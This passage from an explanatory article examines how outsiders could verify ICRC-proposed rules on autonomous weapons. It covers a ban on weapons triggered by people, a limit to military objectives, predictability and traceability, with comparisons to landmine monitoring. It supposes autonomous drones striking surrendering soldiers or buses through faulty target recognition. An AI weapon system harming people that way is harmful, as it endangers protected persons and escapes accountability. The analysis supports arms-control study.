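Surgeons recognised the patterns in mine injuries only after treating many patients, and patterns in the harm from autonomous weapons could emerge the same way. They would probably appear in who gets hit rather than in the wounds. The ICRC doubts that a weapon using a stored target profile could reliably recognise surrender, because a soldier putting down a rifle and one raising it to fire may look alike to a sensor. If hospitals in one area began to receive many soldiers whom drones had hit while they were surrendering, investigators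 would have a reason to ask whether the drones were autonomous. Human operators can also commit the crime of attacking surrendering soldiers, so the pattern would not prove autonomy.

To find such a pattern, investigators would need the time and place of each attack. The ICRC would find it hard to publish these details, since it withheld even the names of its hospitals in 1991. It could look for the pattern privately and raise it with the armed force, but other researchers could not check the result.

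Mines also remain in the ground for years, and clearance teams often recover them intact, whereas the radar-seeking munition destroys itself.

### Which proposed rules could outsiders check?

In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed two additions to the experts' text that resemble the landmine ban more than a software standard. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine.

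The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December 2025 draft included such a limit, but it was gone by July.

The ICRC also wanted to keep the requirements that the adopted report dropped, such as predictability and traceability. Outsiders could check some of these requirements much more easily than others.

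| Proposed rule | Evidence outsiders might find | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons triggered by people | A captured weapon whose software recognises people; manuals or advertising that describe this function | Proof that the weapon can attack people without an operator's approval |
| Only military objectives by nature | The kind of object the weapon struck, from wreckage and satellite images | Proof that the software selected the object, and that the strike was not a malfunction |
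| Predictability | Repeated strikes that make no apparent military sense | Trial results, and what the crew expected the weapon to do |
| Traceability | Whether a captured weapon keeps a log | The complete log of the disputed strike |

The limit to military objectives by nature would spare investigators one of their hardest questions, whether a civilian object had become a lawful target. Under existing law, if a drone destroys a city bus, investigators have to find out who was on board and what the attackers knew, because the bus may have been a lawful target if soldiers were using it. Under the limit, crews could not use an autonomous weapon against a bus at all, even one full of soldiers. The same would be true of the propane tanks that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly learned to recognise, so investigators would not have to establish whether the petrol station supplied the army.

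The owner could still say that it had set the weapon to attack tanks and the weapon hit the bus by mistake. That would be plausible for one bus but much less so for ten. Investigators with a captured drone could also check whether its target list included buses, if the owner had not encrypted the list.

Because the ban on weapons triggered by people would cover development as well as use, outsiders might discover a breach before anyone was hurt. For example, a manufacturer's advertisement for a drone that can find and attack infantry by itself would be strong evidence against its government. But the ban would not cover a munition triggered by military trucks, even though it could kill the drivers. States could also disagree about borderline cases. Parties to the landmine treaty still dispute whether it covers antivehicle mines with fuses sensitive enough for a person to set off.

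Outsiders could seldom check whether a weapon is predictable, because that depends on what its user can foresee. A strike that looks senseless from the ground may be exactly what the crew expected, and a weapon that has hit only tanks may have done so by luck. A traceability rule would leave the log with the weapon's owner. These requirements would still be useful to military lawyers and testers, who have the records and could reject a weapon that failed to meet them. The ICRC treats the requirements as a complement to its own additions. Anews reported that, after the Review Conference, the ICRC again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that directly target people.

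Both of the ICRC's additions apply only to autonomous weapons, so an armed force accused of sending an autonomous drone after infantry could reply that a pilot had been flying it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. To tell whether a pilot had been flying the drone, an outsider who could see that it had hit a bus would still need the kinds of technical evidence that proved so hard to obtain in Libya.

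Landmine monitors face a simpler version of this problem. The 1997 treaty allows a soldier to set off a directional mine, such as the American Claymore, by remote command, but prohibits using it with a tripwire. Monitors who find the mine can look for the wire, whereas the equivalent in a drone may be a single software setting.

Negotiators could reduce this difficulty by banning the capability to attack people autonomously. A captured drone with that capability would then be evidence of a breach, even if a pilot had been flying it. This would not work for the limit on targets, because a pilot could lawfully use the same drone to attack a bus carrying soldiers. For those strikes, a treaty could presume that any drone with an autonomous mode was operating in that mode, unless the owner opened a sealed record of the operator's command. Governments that refuse to disclose such records today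 would probably resist that presumption too.
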